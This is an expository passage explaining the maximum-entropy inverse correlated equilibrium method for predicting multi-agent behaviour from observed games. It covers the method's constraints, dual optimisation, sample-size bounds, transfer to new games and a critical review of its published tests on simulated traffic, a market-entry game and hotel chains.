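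Waugh and colleagues make this second step using linear programming. For a fixed $f$, they maximise $w \cdot v_f(P) - t$ over all $w$ and $t$, where $t$ must be at least as large as every observed gain. The maximum is zero if no weights violate the inequality. If some do, scaling them up makes the violation arbitrarily large, so there is no maximum. Every linear program has a dual, a second program whose solution is tied to the first's. Here the dual is the search for a mixture, and the duality theorem implies that a mixture exists exactly when the first maximum is zero. Duality thus shows that a single mixture works for every $w$, whereas finding a different one for each $w$ would be trivial.

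The infinitely many conditions are now a finite list of linear ones. With ten players, ten actions each and two features, there are about 1,800 equations, two for each deviation that replaces a single action. They involve about 810,000 mixing numbers as well as the ten billion outcome probabilities, so the method of computation matters.

The polytope always contains the observed behaviour, so it is never empty. It usually contains many other joint strategies too, and MaxEnt ICE predicts the one with the most entropy. Because the polytope is closed and convex, the worst-case guarantee for log loss applies, although with a small sample the agents' true behaviour may lie slightly outside the polytope.

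### When the observer knows something about the weights

Strong rationality also guards against some strange possibilities, such as drivers who enjoy sitting in traffic. An observer may be willing to rule these out. Suppose we measure each feature so that more of it is better, for example minutes saved instead of minutes spent, and assume that no weight is negative. The equation then becomes an inequality in every feature:

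$$v_f(P) \le \sum_g \eta_{fg}\, v_g(\tilde P).$$

This is because only nonnegative weights can now show that a prediction is bad. If some mixture of the observed changes is at least as large as the change from $f$ in every feature, that mixture gains at least as much as $f$ under all such weights.

Dropping conditions makes the polytope larger, so the maximum-entropy prediction has at least as much entropy as before and may move further from the data. Dropping them helps when there is little data and the assumption is right, but if the assumption is wrong, the guarantee about regret no longer holds for the agents' true weights.

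In the basic setup, all agents share the same weights. The observer can instead give each driver their own weights by treating Ann's safety and Bob's safety as separate features. This adds conditions and shrinks the polytope.

### Predicting drivers who obey a traffic light

Suppose the observer has watched Ann and Bob obey a traffic light in Chicken. Half of the time Ann stays and Bob swerves, and half of the time it is the reverse. The drivers are symmetric, so each has these deviations:

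| Deviation | Average change in safety | Average change in ground |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Swerve instead of staying | 0 | −1/2 |
| Stay instead of swerving | −1/2 | 0 |

The mixtures of these three points fill a triangle, in which neither change is positive and the two changes add up to at least −1/2.

A prediction assigns probability $c$ to a crash, $a$ to Ann going first, $b$ to Bob going first and $s$ to both swerving. If Ann swerves instead of staying, a crash becomes Ann giving way, and Ann going first becomes both swerving, so the change is $(c, -a)$. If she stays instead of swerving, the change is $(-b, s)$. Bob's changes are $(c, -b)$ and $(-a, s)$.

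All four points must lie in the triangle. Neither coordinate can be positive, so $c = 0$ and $s = 0$. The coordinates must also add up to at least −1/2, so neither $a$ nor $b$ can exceed 1/2. Since $a$ and $b$ now sum to 1, both equal 1/2. The polytope therefore contains only the traffic light, and the log loss is 1 bit, the lowest possible.

Each restriction comes from a particular choice of weights. If the drivers cared only about safety, the traffic light would leave them with no regret, but any chance of a crash would give them some. If they cared only about gaining ground, the light would again leave them with no regret, but any chance of both swerving would give them some. If they disliked gaining ground, a driver who went first more than half of the time would have more regret than either driver has under the light. Assuming that no weight is negative rules out this last case, which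 is far-fetched. Any split between "Ann goes first" and "Bob goes first" is then allowed, and the even split has the most entropy, so the prediction is still the traffic light.

The result is very different if the observer uses the true payoff as the only feature, with a positive weight, and so knows the drivers' rewards up to scale. The observed deviations change the payoff by 0, −1/2 and −1/2, and no deviation under the prediction may gain more than the best of these, which is 0. This is the definition of a correlated equilibrium, so the polytope contains every correlated equilibrium. In the one with the most entropy, the drivers toss independent coins and crash a quarter of the time. Its log loss on the traffic-light data is 2 bits, the same as for an observer who had seen no data.

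Waugh and colleagues count replacing an action with itself as a deviation, so regret never falls below zero. The drivers' strict preference for obeying the light therefore does not affect the single-feature prediction. Without this "do nothing" entry, the observed regret would be −1/2, because every real change makes a driver worse off. A prediction would then have to make every change equally harmful to the driver, and only the traffic light does that.

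The 2010 workshop paper reports a small test with the same problem. In its version of Chicken, a crash costs each driver 10, a driver who goes alone gets 1, and every other outcome is worth 0. One driver went first 60% of the time and the other 40%. With the true payoff as the only feature, the method predicted that each would go first 33.3% of the time, that both would stop 29.7% of the time, and that they would crash 3.7% of the time. This gives a log loss of 1.59 bits on the data, compared with 0.97 for the observed frequencies. Waugh and colleagues call the prediction a correlated equilibrium, but these figures are only approximately one, because a driver who always stopped when told to go would gain about 0.04 on average. Their algorithm is approximate, and the exact maximum-entropy equilibrium has a crash rate of 3.3%.

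So the data matter less when the observer allows for fewer possible rewards. Two features captured the pattern because drivers who care only about safety and drivers who care only about ground object to different outcomes. But two features can still be too few when the drivers share their weights. If Ann always goes first in the data, the polytope rules out crashes and double swerves but allows any split between Ann and Bob, so the method predicts that each goes first half of the time. This happens because regret is the largest gain available to any driver, so a deviation by Ann in the prediction can be balanced by one of Bob's in the data. With separate weights for each driver, the only prediction left is that Ann always goes first.

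Another approach is to estimate which equilibrium the agents are playing. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko, 2026) uses the fact that in games like Chicken, every correlated equilibrium is a mixture of five corners whose positions depend on the payoffs. It fits the reward weights and each corner's share of the mixture together. In a simulated intersection where a signal told drivers what to do, the fit put all its weight on one corner and predicted 86.4% of decisions correctly. A 2013 method, also called ICE but not using the polytope described here, predicted 41.8% correctly. Without the signal, the correlated-equilibrium models did not fit well. The closed-form formulas for the corners also apply only to games with two players and two actions each.

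### What the prediction has in common with the behaviour

Strong rationality covers the true weights, so it gives guarantees about the prediction even though the observer never learns those weights. The simplest guarantee is that if no observed agent could gain more than ε by deviating, then no agent in the prediction can either. So if the observed agents play an approximate correlated equilibrium, the prediction is also an approximate correlated equilibrium, at least as close to an exact one as the observed play.

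In a two-player game where one player's gain is always the other's loss, the prediction also yields an approximate Nash equilibrium. Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be how often each player uses each action, ignoring any coordination between them, and let $u$ be the first player's reward. If the regret is at most ε, the first player can't gain more than ε by always playing some action $x$, and the second can't gain more than ε by always playing some action $y$. Adding these two inequalities cancels the rewards from the joint strategy itself and leaves

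$$u(x, P_2) - u(P_1, y) \le 2\varepsilon.$$

This holds for every $x$ and $y$, so it also holds on average when the second player draws $y$ from $P_2$. The first player therefore can't gain more than 2ε by deviating when both choose independently, and the same goes for the second. The 2ε bound uses regret over all deviations. If the observer checks only deviations that replace a single action, the bound grows with the number of actions.

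Strong rationality doesn't preserve the agents' total reward, often called social welfare. Regret depends on how much an agent could gain by changing its action, not on how well off everyone is to begin with. Ann and Bob earn a total of 5 under the traffic light, but only 4 in the single-feature prediction.

An observer who wants the total reward to match can add the constraint that, for each feature, the predicted average summed over all agents equals the observed one. The predicted and observed totals are then equal whatever the weights are, as in Abbeel and Ng's single-agent method, and the set stays convex because the constraint is linear. In the single-feature example, the prediction changes from coin tosses to a 1/16 chance of a crash and a 5/16 chance of each other outcome. The drivers again earn 5 between them, and the log loss on the traffic-light data falls from 2 bits to 1.68.

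Matching rewards can't replace the constraints on regret, though. Suppose that Ann and Bob both swerve five times out of six and crash the rest of the time. Each earns 2.5 on average, the same as under the traffic light. But either driver could gain 1 on average by always doing the opposite, whereas under the light neither could gain anything. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (2024) proves that an agent's possible gain from deviating can grow in proportion to the number of steps in the game, even when the demonstrated behaviour is close to a correlated equilibrium and the learned behaviour earns almost the same reward.

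## How is a prediction computed for an observed game and for a new one?

For a game the observer has watched, MaxEnt ICE solves a convex program, a problem in which any solution that beats its neighbours is also the best overall. The unknowns are the probability $P(a)$ of every outcome and the mixing numbers $\eta_{fg}$:

$$\max_{P,\,\eta} \; H(P) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v_f(P) = \sum_g \eta_{fg}\, v_g(\tilde P) \;\text{ for every deviation } f.$$

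The constraints are those that define the ICE polytope.

An ordinary solver can handle Chicken in this form, but a game where ten players each choose from ten actions has far too many outcomes, so Waugh and colleagues solve the program's dual. For that game with two features, the dual has only about 1,800 unknowns, one for each equation.

### Replacing probabilities with weights

Write $r_f(a)$ for the change in the deviating agent's features at outcome $a$, so that $v_f(P)$ is the average of $r_f(a)$ over the joint strategy. Give each deviation $f$ a vector $\theta_f$ with one multiplier per feature, and consider

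$$H(P) - \sum_f \theta_f \cdot \Big( v_f(P) - \sum_g \eta_{fg}\, v_g(\tilde P) \Big).$$

If $P$ is in the ICE polytope and the mixing numbers fit it, every bracket is zero and the expression equals the entropy of $P$. If we drop the constraints and choose $P$ and $\eta$ freely to maximize the expression, the result is at least the highest entropy in the polytope, so every $\theta$ gives an upper bound on that entropy. The dual problem is to find the $\theta$ with the lowest upper bound. Because the program is convex with linear constraints, this lowest bound equals the highest entropy.

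Both of the free choices have simple answers. The mixing numbers for $f$ only average the gains $\theta_f \cdot v_g(\tilde P)$, so the best choice puts everything on the observed deviation with the largest gain. That gain is the regret of the observed behaviour under the weights $\theta_f$, and the mixing numbers disappear from the problem. For $P$, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$P(a) = \frac{1}{Z(\theta)} \exp\Big( -\sum_f \theta_f \cdot r_f(a) \Big),$$

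where $Z(\theta)$ is the sum of the exponentials over all outcomes. The dual is then

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_f R(\tilde P, \theta_f) + \log Z(\theta).$$

An outcome is unlikely if deviating from it would bring large gains under these weights. The formula closely resembles the one that Ortiz and colleagues found for known payoffs, except that each deviation has a vector of multipliers instead of a single nonnegative one. The vector's entries can have either sign because the observer doesn't know which changes the agents would count as gains. Waugh and colleagues also average the vectors into one estimate of the agents' reward weights, but the prediction doesn't depend on that estimate.

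### The gradient loop

The dual has no constraints other than an optional limit on the size of the weights, so the observer can solve it by repeating a few steps:

1. Compute the prediction $P$ from the current weights.
2. For each deviation $f$, find the observed deviation $g^*$ that gains the most under $\theta_f$.
3. Subtract the predicted feature changes from the observed ones, which gives the gradient $v_{g^*}(\tilde P) - v_f(P)$.
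4. Move $\theta_f$ a small step in the opposite direction, and start again.

In the Chicken example, the observed drivers obey a traffic light. With all weights at zero, the prediction is that each driver tosses a coin. Swerving instead of staying would then change the average (safety, ground) by $(\tfrac14, -\tfrac14)$. The observed deviations all have zero gain, and we break the tie in favor of "do nothing". The gradient for "swerve instead of staying" is therefore $(0,0) - (\tfrac14, -\tfrac14) = (-\tfrac14, \tfrac14)$, and a step of size 1 moves its weights to $(\tfrac14, -\tfrac14)$. The same calculation gives "stay instead of swerving" the weights $(-\tfrac14, \tfrac14)$. These weights affect every outcome equally, so the prediction doesn't change.

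On the second pass, under the weights $(\tfrac14, -\tfrac14)$, the observed deviation with the largest gain is now "swerve instead of staying", which changes the features by $(0, -\tfrac12)$. The gradient is $(0, -\tfrac12) - (\tfrac14, -\tfrac14) = (-\tfrac14, -\tfrac14)$, so the weights become $(\tfrac12, 0)$. Those for "stay instead of swerving" become $(0, \tfrac12)$. The chances of a crash and of a double swerve each fall from 25% to 13%, and the chance of each of the other two outcomes rises to 37%.

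With the new weights, "swerve instead of staying" counts only safety, so it penalises crashes, where swerving would have made a driver safer. "Stay instead of swerving" counts only ground gained, so it penalises double swerves, where a driver could have gained ground by staying.

Progress isn't always steady, because the best observed deviation can change abruptly from one pass to the next. With the same step size and the same rule for ties, the third pass raises the chance of a crash to 18% and the fourth lowers it to 11%. Waugh and colleagues therefore shrink the steps in proportion to one over the square root of the number of passes. Their algorithm also multiplies the weights by a factor at each step instead of adding to them, so it stores the positive and negative parts of each weight separately.

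The paper gives a formula for how many passes of the algorithm are enough. For a game with 84 deviations and four features, scaled so that no deviation changes a feature by more than 1, the formula gives about 1,160 passes to bring the dual within 0.1 of its minimum. But it leaves out the limit on the total size of the weights, and the standard analysis of this kind of algorithm multiplies the number of passes by the square of that limit. In practice, an observer can ignore the formula. The dual gives an upper bound on the best achievable value and any valid prediction gives a lower bound, so the algorithm can stop once the two are close.

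### Weights that grow without limit

In the traffic-light example, the loop never quite finishes. Suppose the weights are $(t, 0)$ for "swerve instead of staying" and $(0, t)$ for "stay instead of swerving", as they were after the second pass with $t = \tfrac12$. The observed regret is zero for every positive $t$, so only $Z$ matters, and it keeps falling as $t$ grows:

| $t$ | Upper bound on entropy (bits) | Predicted chance of a crash |
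|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.45 | 13% |
| 1 | 1.18 | 6% |
| 2 | 1.03 | 0.9% |
| 5 | 1.00007 | 0.002% |

The exact answer is the traffic light, with an entropy of 1 bit and no crashes. As with the prisoner's dilemma, no finite weights can produce it. *On the Geometry of Discrete Exponential Families* (2009) describes the same problem in statistics. When the observed averages lie on the boundary of what is possible, the fit keeps improving as the parameters go to infinity in certain directions. Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2007) prove in *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization* that, for ordinary maximum entropy, the predictions converge to the right distribution even if the weights have no limit.

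An observer may not want the exact answer anyway, since a single crash would then give an infinite log loss. Waugh and colleagues add a slack variable $\nu$, which lets the program miss each equation by up to $\nu$ in each feature, at a penalty of $C\nu$. In the dual, this limits the total size of the weights to $C$. Chicken has four deviations that change anything, two per driver, so $t$ can't exceed $C/4$. With $C = 8$, the predicted probability of a crash is 0.9%. The log loss is 1.03 bits instead of 1 on drivers who obey the light, and 6.8 bits on a crash.

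Slack also makes sense when there is little data because, as Dudík and colleagues point out, a sample's averages almost never equal the true ones. But $C$ is hard to choose. Waugh and colleagues advise making it at least as large as the total size of the agents' true reward weights, because a smaller value excludes those weights. If the observer doesn't know their size, they suggest solving the observed game without slack and using the size of the estimated weights. This doesn't help with the traffic light, where the estimated weights are infinite.

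### What a pass costs

The dual has far fewer unknowns than the original program, but each pass still sums exponentials over every outcome to find $Z$ and the predicted feature changes. Seven drivers with four routes each have $4^7 = 16{,}384$ outcomes, which a computer can go through almost instantly. Twenty drivers have about 1.1 trillion, and each additional driver quadruples the work.

Even so, this improved on the method in Waugh and colleagues' 2010 workshop paper. That method adjusted the probability of every outcome directly and used linear programming at each step to search for the reward weights under which the prediction did worst.

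The sum becomes manageable in games with structure, such as graphical games, where each player's reward depends only on the actions of a few neighbours. Ortiz and colleagues show that when the payoffs of such a game are known, its maximum-entropy equilibrium splits into one factor per player, each involving only that player's neighbourhood. The MaxEnt ICE formula splits in the same way if each player's features also depend only on that neighbourhood.

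In another pricing game, twenty shops along a street each choose one of four prices and lose customers only to the shops next door. There are again 1.1 trillion outcomes, but each shop's features depend on only $4^3 = 64$ combinations of prices. An algorithm can work along the street one shop at a time, keeping a running total for each pair of prices at the last two shops. It needs little more than a thousand additions. Ziebart's taxi model used a similar method to avoid listing every route. According to Waugh and colleagues, this approach works for any graphical game whose network is close enough to a tree, and for games that unfold over a fixed number of steps.

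Traffic doesn't have this structure, because every driver on a road slows down all the others. An observer who treats the seven drivers as interchangeable could group the outcomes by how many drivers take each route, which leaves only 120 cases. When no such shortcut exists, the observer can estimate the sums by sampling. Ortiz and colleagues suggest Gibbs sampling, which redraws one player's action at a time given everyone else's actions.

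The method of Feik and colleagues avoids the sum because it needs only each player's best response to what the others did. But it produces a set of weights rather than a probability for every outcome, so predicting play still requires solving for an equilibrium.

### How many observations are enough?

Estimating the frequencies of 16,384 outcomes would take a very large sample. MaxEnt ICE needs a much smaller one because it uses the data only through the average feature changes $v_g(\tilde P)$. Each of the seven drivers has 12 ways to replace one route with another, which makes 84 deviations. With four features (time, distance, fuel and time spent stopped), the observer has to estimate only $84 \times 4 = 336$ averages.

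Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of $M$ independent observations is likely to be from the true average. If the quantity varies over a range of width 1, the chance of an error larger than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2M\varepsilon^2}$. The chance that at least one of the averages is off by this much is at most the sum of the separate chances. Setting this sum equal to a tolerated risk $\delta$ and solving for $M$ gives the bound in the longer version of the paper, which Waugh and colleagues posted in 2013:

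$$M \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2} \log \frac{2\,|\Phi|\,K}{\delta},$$

where $|\Phi|$ is the number of deviations, $K$ is the number of features and the logarithm is natural. For an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence, this is $50 \times \log 13{,}440$, or about 476 observations. Even if no two of them were alike, they would cover less than 3% of the possible outcomes.

The bound grows slowly with the size of the game. An eighth driver would quadruple the number of outcomes to 65,536 but add only 12 deviations, so the observer would need six more observations.

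The 2011 version of the paper has a constant four times as large, which raises the requirement to about 1,902 observations. The constant depends on how one measures the range of feature changes. A change can be positive or negative, so if the largest change in either direction is 1, the range has a width of 2 and Hoeffding's inequality gives the larger number. The figure of 476 is right if the range, from the most negative change to the most positive, has a width of 1.

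An error of 0.1 can also be large relative to the regret being measured. By the theorem, the observed regret exceeds the true regret by at most the error $\varepsilon$ times the largest feature change times the total size of the reward weights. In Chicken the largest change is 1 and the weights (1, 1) have a total size of 2, so an error of 0.1 allows the regret to be off by 0.2. The polite drivers, who never crash but swerve too often, have a regret of only 0.25. Cutting the error to 0.01 takes a hundred times as much data, which for the seven drivers is about 47,500 observations, nearly three times the number of outcomes.

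The theorem also assumes that the observations are independent draws from the same joint strategy, which is doubtful if drivers change their route after a traffic jam the day before. It bounds regret, not log loss. For ordinary maximum entropy with features between 0 and 1, Dudík and colleagues bound the log loss. With four features, 476 observations and 95% confidence, the loss exceeds that of the best exponential model by at most 0.21 bits for each unit of that model's total weight. This does not guarantee a low loss if the best exponential model is itself poor.

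### One model for many games

In their 2010 paper, Waugh and colleagues left transfer to future work. Transfer means predicting behaviour in a game nobody has observed, and the later papers offer two methods for it.

One of them, conditional ICE, fits a single model to a whole family of games. On some mornings the road is wet and on others a lane is closed, which changes the travel times, but the drivers always have the same routes to choose from. "Take the side road instead of the highway" is therefore a possible deviation every morning. Waugh and colleagues apply the ICE constraints to feature changes averaged over the games, and maximise the average entropy of the predictions. The solution for a game $G$ is

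$$P(a \mid G) = \frac{1}{Z_G(\theta)} \exp\Big( -\sum_f \theta_f \cdot r_f(a, G) \Big),$$

with the same $\theta$ in every game. For a new game, the observer works out the new feature changes and puts them into the formula, with no further fitting. Because only the averages matter, it is enough to have seen each past game once.

Suppose an observer has learned the weights from the traffic light with $C = 4$, so that $t = 1$ and crashes have a probability of 6%. The crossing then becomes more dangerous, and a crash gives each driver a safety of −9 instead of 0, so swerving to avoid one improves safety by 10 instead of 1. The formula lowers the probability of a crash to about one in a billion and leaves the probability of both drivers swerving at 6%. This seems sensible, though the observer has never seen a crash at either crossing.

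Suppose the crossing stays the same but the city removes the light. None of the features change, so the formula still predicts that exactly one driver will go first 88% of the time, even though nothing coordinates the drivers any more. The weights describe how the drivers behaved with a signal, and the formula has no input the observer could use to account for its removal.

Conditional ICE therefore requires the deviations, the meaning of the features, and the way the agents coordinate to stay the same. Its guarantee is also weaker than strong rationality in a single game, because the predicted regret is guaranteed to be no higher than the observed regret only on average over the games. It may be higher on wet mornings if it is lower on dry ones. The guarantee is informative about a new game only if that game is drawn from the same distribution as the old ones.

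### Games with different actions

If the city builds a new highway, conditional ICE has no weights for "take the new highway instead of the side road". For such cases Waugh and colleagues assume what they call transfer rationality. There is some constant $\kappa > 0$ such that, for every choice of reward weights, the regret in the new game is at most $\kappa$ times the regret in the old one:

$$\bar R(\bar P, w) \le \kappa\, R(P, w) \quad \text{for every } w,$$

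where the bars mark the new game. Drivers who choose their routes well now will then also choose well when the highway opens.

The observer solves a new program for each new game. It looks like the original one, except that the feature changes on the left of each equation come from the new game while the mixtures on the right still come from the old data:

$$\max_{P,\,\eta,\,\nu} \; H(P) - C\nu \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Big| \bar v_f(P) - \sum_g \eta_{fg}\, v_g(\tilde P) \Big| \le \nu \;\text{ in every feature, for every } f.$$

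Adding a fifth route increases the seven drivers' deviations from 84 to 140, and each of the 140 has to match a mixture of the original 84. The program works for any number of players and actions, as long as the features are the same. In Waugh and colleagues' tests, it predicted better than a logistic model on all four altered versions of a routing game.

The constant $\kappa$ no longer appears, because Waugh and colleagues treat it as part of the regret measured in the old game. They acknowledge that the observer doesn't know $\kappa$ and that transfer rationality may not hold. Slack is therefore essential in a new game, where it's possible that no joint strategy satisfies the constraints. In the observed game, the behaviour itself always satisfies them.

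The more dangerous crossing is such a game. If drivers obey the light there, a driver who stays instead of swerving changes average safety by −5. This is far outside the triangle of changes observed under the old light, where no change is below −1/2. Every other joint strategy also breaks a constraint. With $\kappa = 1$, the program needs a slack of at least 0.69 to give an answer. The table compares that answer with three others for the same crossing.

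| Method | Crash | Ann goes first | Bob goes first | Both swerve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional ICE, $t = 1$ | about 0% | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| Transfer rationality, $\kappa = 1$, least slack | 7% | 12% | 12% | 69% |
| Transfer rationality, $\kappa = 10$ | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Transfer rationality, no negative weights | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The prediction in the second row is absurd, because it includes more crashes than the observer saw even though crashes are now ten times as harmful. This happens because the program requires regret to stay low under every choice of weights, including those of drivers who enjoy danger. Such a driver could gain 1/2 on average by ignoring the signal to swerve at the old light, and could gain 5 at the new crossing. The program counts this larger gain as a serious violation, and avoids much of it by predicting fewer of the outcomes in which one driver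 gives way.

Setting $\kappa$ to 10 solves the problem here because it makes the triangle ten times as large. But it also allows ten times as much regret under ordinary weights, which matters if the observed drivers make mistakes. When it is plausible that no weight is negative, assuming so seems better because it rules out drivers who enjoy danger and leaves the other constraints unchanged.

A large slack $\nu$ is a sign that the old data may be a poor guide to the new game. Waugh and colleagues prove that, for any weights, the predicted regret exceeds the observed regret by at most $\nu$ times the total size of the weights. In the second row of the table, the bound on regret for drivers with weights (1, 1) is 1.38. Their actual regret is 0.57, while obeying the light would leave them with none. Conditional ICE gives no such sign, because its formula produces probabilities for any game that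 has the right deviations.

### What the mathematics leaves open

Both methods assume that the agents' reward weights carry over to the new game. If drivers started to care more about fuel, for example, neither program would detect the change. Transfer rationality also assumes that regret stays about the same size, although people may make larger mistakes on a road they have never driven before.

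Even perfectly rational agents with unchanged weights could settle on a different equilibrium in the new game. *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* (2016) studies players observed in several related games. It assumes that they play a correlated equilibrium in each game but makes no assumption about how they select it. Low regret is compatible with any selection, so an observer can't tell from a bound on regret whether drivers who used to take turns will continue to do so.

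Stronger guarantees are possible for narrower classes of games. *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2026) covers systems that respond linearly to the agents' actions, with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. The method recovers the parameters of each agent's cost function from an observed Nash equilibrium, then uses them to predict behaviour in a system that responds slightly differently. When the agents face no additional constraints, and both the change in the system and the error in the parameters are small, the prediction error grows at most in proportion to the two. An observer can therefore judge in advance how well a prediction is likely to hold in the changed system, whereas with transfer rationality the observer learns the slack only after solving the program. Experiments with real robots supported transfer to similar systems.

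## How accurate were the predictions in tests?

Waugh and his co-authors tested MaxEnt ICE on simulated drivers, people playing an economic game and hotel chains in Texas. Only the driver test required predictions in a game that the method had not observed. In the other two tests, the researchers held back part of the data, so the results show how well the method predicts more of the same behaviour. The Chicken test in the 2010 workshop paper by Waugh and colleagues had no new game, held-out data or baseline.

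### Seven drivers on their way home

In the routing game, seven drivers leave the office at rush hour and each choose one of four routes home. The roads differ in capacity, so some jam more easily or are affected more by accidents. On arriving home, each driver records the four reward features: time, distance, fuel used and time spent standing still.

The drivers were simulated. Waugh and colleagues chose reward weights that made the drivers care mainly about time and slightly about fuel. They then computed an approximate correlated equilibrium with close to the highest total reward and drew the observations from it. This set-up helps the method in that the drivers do have low regret, but it doesn't favor the entropy step, because the equilibrium wasn't chosen for its entropy.

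The test compared MaxEnt ICE with three other methods:

- Counting uses the observed frequency of each outcome, smoothed so that outcomes nobody has seen keep a small probability.
- The logistic model makes the probability of an outcome proportional to $e^{w \cdot f(a)}$, where $f(a)$ lists the features of outcome $a$, and fits the weights $w$ to the data.
- The single-agent method is the maximum-entropy model from the taxi study, fitted to each driver separately.

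The game of Chicken with a traffic light illustrates a weakness of the last two methods. The single-agent method models each driver separately, so it can at best learn that each stays half of the time. It therefore predicts a crash in a quarter of cases, although the light prevents all crashes.

The logistic model can reproduce the traffic light, but only by giving ground a negative weight, as if the drivers disliked gaining it. This is because the two drivers together gain 3 units of ground when one goes first and 4 when both swerve, and drivers who obey the light never both swerve. The model also needs a large positive weight on safety to rule out crashes. The negative weight does no harm until the game changes. Suppose the two drivers together now gain 5 units of ground, instead of 3, when one goes first. With a weight of −3 on ground, the predicted chance that both swerve jumps from 2%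 to 91%, even though each driver now has more reason not to swerve.

Conditional ICE's prediction changes in the sensible direction because its formula depends on what a driver could gain by deviating. With the weights from the earlier example ($t = 1$), the predicted chance that both drivers swerve falls from 6% to about 0.1%.

### How much data the method needed

Waugh and colleagues built the true distribution themselves, so they could compute each method's expected log loss against it without a test sample. With few observations, MaxEnt ICE had the lowest loss of the four methods, and it came close to its own best result after 16 observations.

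Sixteen observations cover at most 0.1% of the 16,384 possible outcomes, but they contain 112 individual route choices. The sampling bound from the previous section is far more pessimistic than the test results. With 16 observations, it guarantees only that the average feature changes are accurate to within about 0.55 of their range, which is nearly useless. One likely reason is that the bound allows for the most variable data possible, whereas these drivers followed a fairly concentrated pattern.

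Counting overtook MaxEnt ICE only after about 10,000 observations. Given enough data, counting always converges to the true distribution, but MaxEnt ICE may not, because it uses only the average feature changes. Since counting overtook it, MaxEnt ICE must have levelled off above the lowest possible loss.

The crossing point also depends on how heavily the counting method smooths its frequencies. Waugh and colleagues say only that they used a uniform prior. If this meant adding one imaginary observation of every outcome, 10,000 real observations would still make up only 38% of the total, and lighter smoothing would probably have let counting catch up sooner. Smoothing is less likely to explain the advantage at 16 observations, because a method that only counts has very little data at that point, however it smooths.

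### Four altered road networks

The same paper contains the only published test of MaxEnt ICE on games not in its training data. Waugh and colleagues trained it on the original routing game and predicted behaviour in four altered versions. In the first, the city builds a highway that gives every driver a fifth route. In the second, an eighth driver joins. In the third, a gas shortage makes fuel economy matter more to the drivers. In the fourth, construction delays traffic on the main road.

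The table gives the log loss of each method. The true distribution has a loss of about 2.7 in these games. The last column shows how much of the logistic model's excess loss (the amount above 2.7) MaxEnt ICE removed.

| Altered game | Possible outcomes | Logistic model | MaxEnt ICE | Excess removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New highway | 78,125 | 4.177 | 3.093 | 73% |
| Eighth driver | 65,536 | 4.060 | 3.477 | 43% |
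| Gas shortage | 16,384 | 3.498 | 3.137 | 45% |
| Construction | 16,384 | 3.345 | 2.965 | 59% |

MaxEnt ICE did better in all four games, and its lead was largest on the new highway. The difference there was 1.08 in log loss, so MaxEnt ICE typically gave the actual outcome about two or three times as much probability as the logistic model did, depending on whether the losses are in bits or use natural logarithms. In the gas shortage, the factor is only 1.3 or 1.4.

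However, something is wrong with the scale of the losses. Waugh and colleagues report that a uniform prediction has a loss of about 6.8 in all four games. With 16,384 equally likely outcomes, the loss should be 14 bits, or 9.7 with natural logarithms, and higher still in the two games with more outcomes. Grouping the outcomes by how many drivers take each route doesn't explain the figure, because it would give 6.9 bits for the original four routes, which is close, but 8.4 bits once there is a fifth. The numbers in the table are therefore safe to compare only with one another, and the percentages in the last column are valid only if the figure of 2.7 is on the same scale.

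The gas shortage is an odd test for a method that assumes unchanged reward weights because, according to the paper, it changes only what the drivers want, not the structure of the game. If their routes and features are the same as before, the transfer program gets no new input and makes the same prediction as for the original game. That prediction can be accurate only if the drivers behave much as they did before. The loss was lower here than in the game with an eighth driver, which suggests that they did.

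The transfer test is missing a baseline. In the gas shortage and the construction game, the drivers and routes are the same as before, so an observer could predict that everyone will behave as they did in the old game. Waugh and colleagues left counting out of the test because it generally can't handle new routes or drivers, but it would have worked in these two cases. They also dropped the single-agent method, so the logistic model is the only method left for comparison. The Chicken example shows that this model can go badly wrong when a game changes.

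Waugh and colleagues report each figure without an error range, so it is hard to tell how much the results would change with another sample of observations. They also don't say how they chose the equilibrium in each altered game. Presumably they again took one with a high total reward. If so, the drivers settled on the same kind of equilibrium before and after the change, and the test doesn't cover the case in which a new road upsets an established pattern.

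### People and hotel chains

The longer version of the paper, which Waugh and colleagues posted in 2013, adds two tests on real behaviour. In these tests, nobody knows the true distribution, and the agents may not have low regret.

The first test uses 30,000 observations of people playing a market-entry game. Four players decide at the same time whether to enter a market, and entering pays less as more players enter. As in Chicken, each player wants to enter while the others stay out.

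MaxEnt ICE was clearly the most accurate when the models used only one feature. After Waugh and colleagues added features describing what the players had done earlier, logistic regression predicted better on small samples.

This reverses the result of the routing game, where the method did especially well with small samples. The number of quantities to estimate probably explains part of the difference. Each of the four players has two possible deviations, "enter instead of staying out" and the reverse, for eight in total. MaxEnt ICE has to estimate how each of the eight would change every feature, whereas the logistic model needs one average per feature. With ten features, MaxEnt ICE needs 80 averages and the logistic model needs 10.

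History may also make strategic reasoning less useful. If a player who entered last time tends to enter again, a model can learn the habit without knowing the player's incentives. A feature affects MaxEnt ICE's predictions only if a deviation would change it, and a player's past entry rate is the same whether or not the player enters now. MaxEnt ICE can therefore use the rate only in a form such as "past entry rate if the player enters, and zero otherwise".

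The second test used 2,205 observations of decisions by hotel chains in Texas. Waugh and colleagues compared each method with a model that uses no features and so predicts the same mixture of decisions everywhere. MaxEnt ICE did 6.3% better than this model, while the two baselines did 4.3% and 2.6% better. If these are reductions in log loss, MaxEnt ICE was about 2% better than the stronger baseline. In the altered routing games, it did between 10% and 26% better than the logistic model.

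MaxEnt ICE had no advantage in predicting whether any chain would act, but it was better at predicting what the chains did when at least one acted. It would therefore have given no extra help to an investor who wanted to know whether a town was about to get a new hotel, though it might have helped one who already knew that some chain was coming.

The modest gain for hotels is not surprising, because a hotel chain surely considers many things that no data set records, whereas four features completely determined the simulated drivers' rewards. A lower loss may also have been impossible. In the routing game we can compare each result with the loss of the true distribution, but for hotels nobody knows how much of the remaining loss is due to chance.

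### Later tests of related methods

Nobody appears to have published a later test of MaxEnt ICE itself. The closest evidence comes from methods that share one or two of its components.

The correlated quantal response equilibrium of Zhao and colleagues, described earlier, is similar but requires known payoffs. It is scored on the same data used to fit its limits on the gain from deviating, so the results measure fit rather than prediction.

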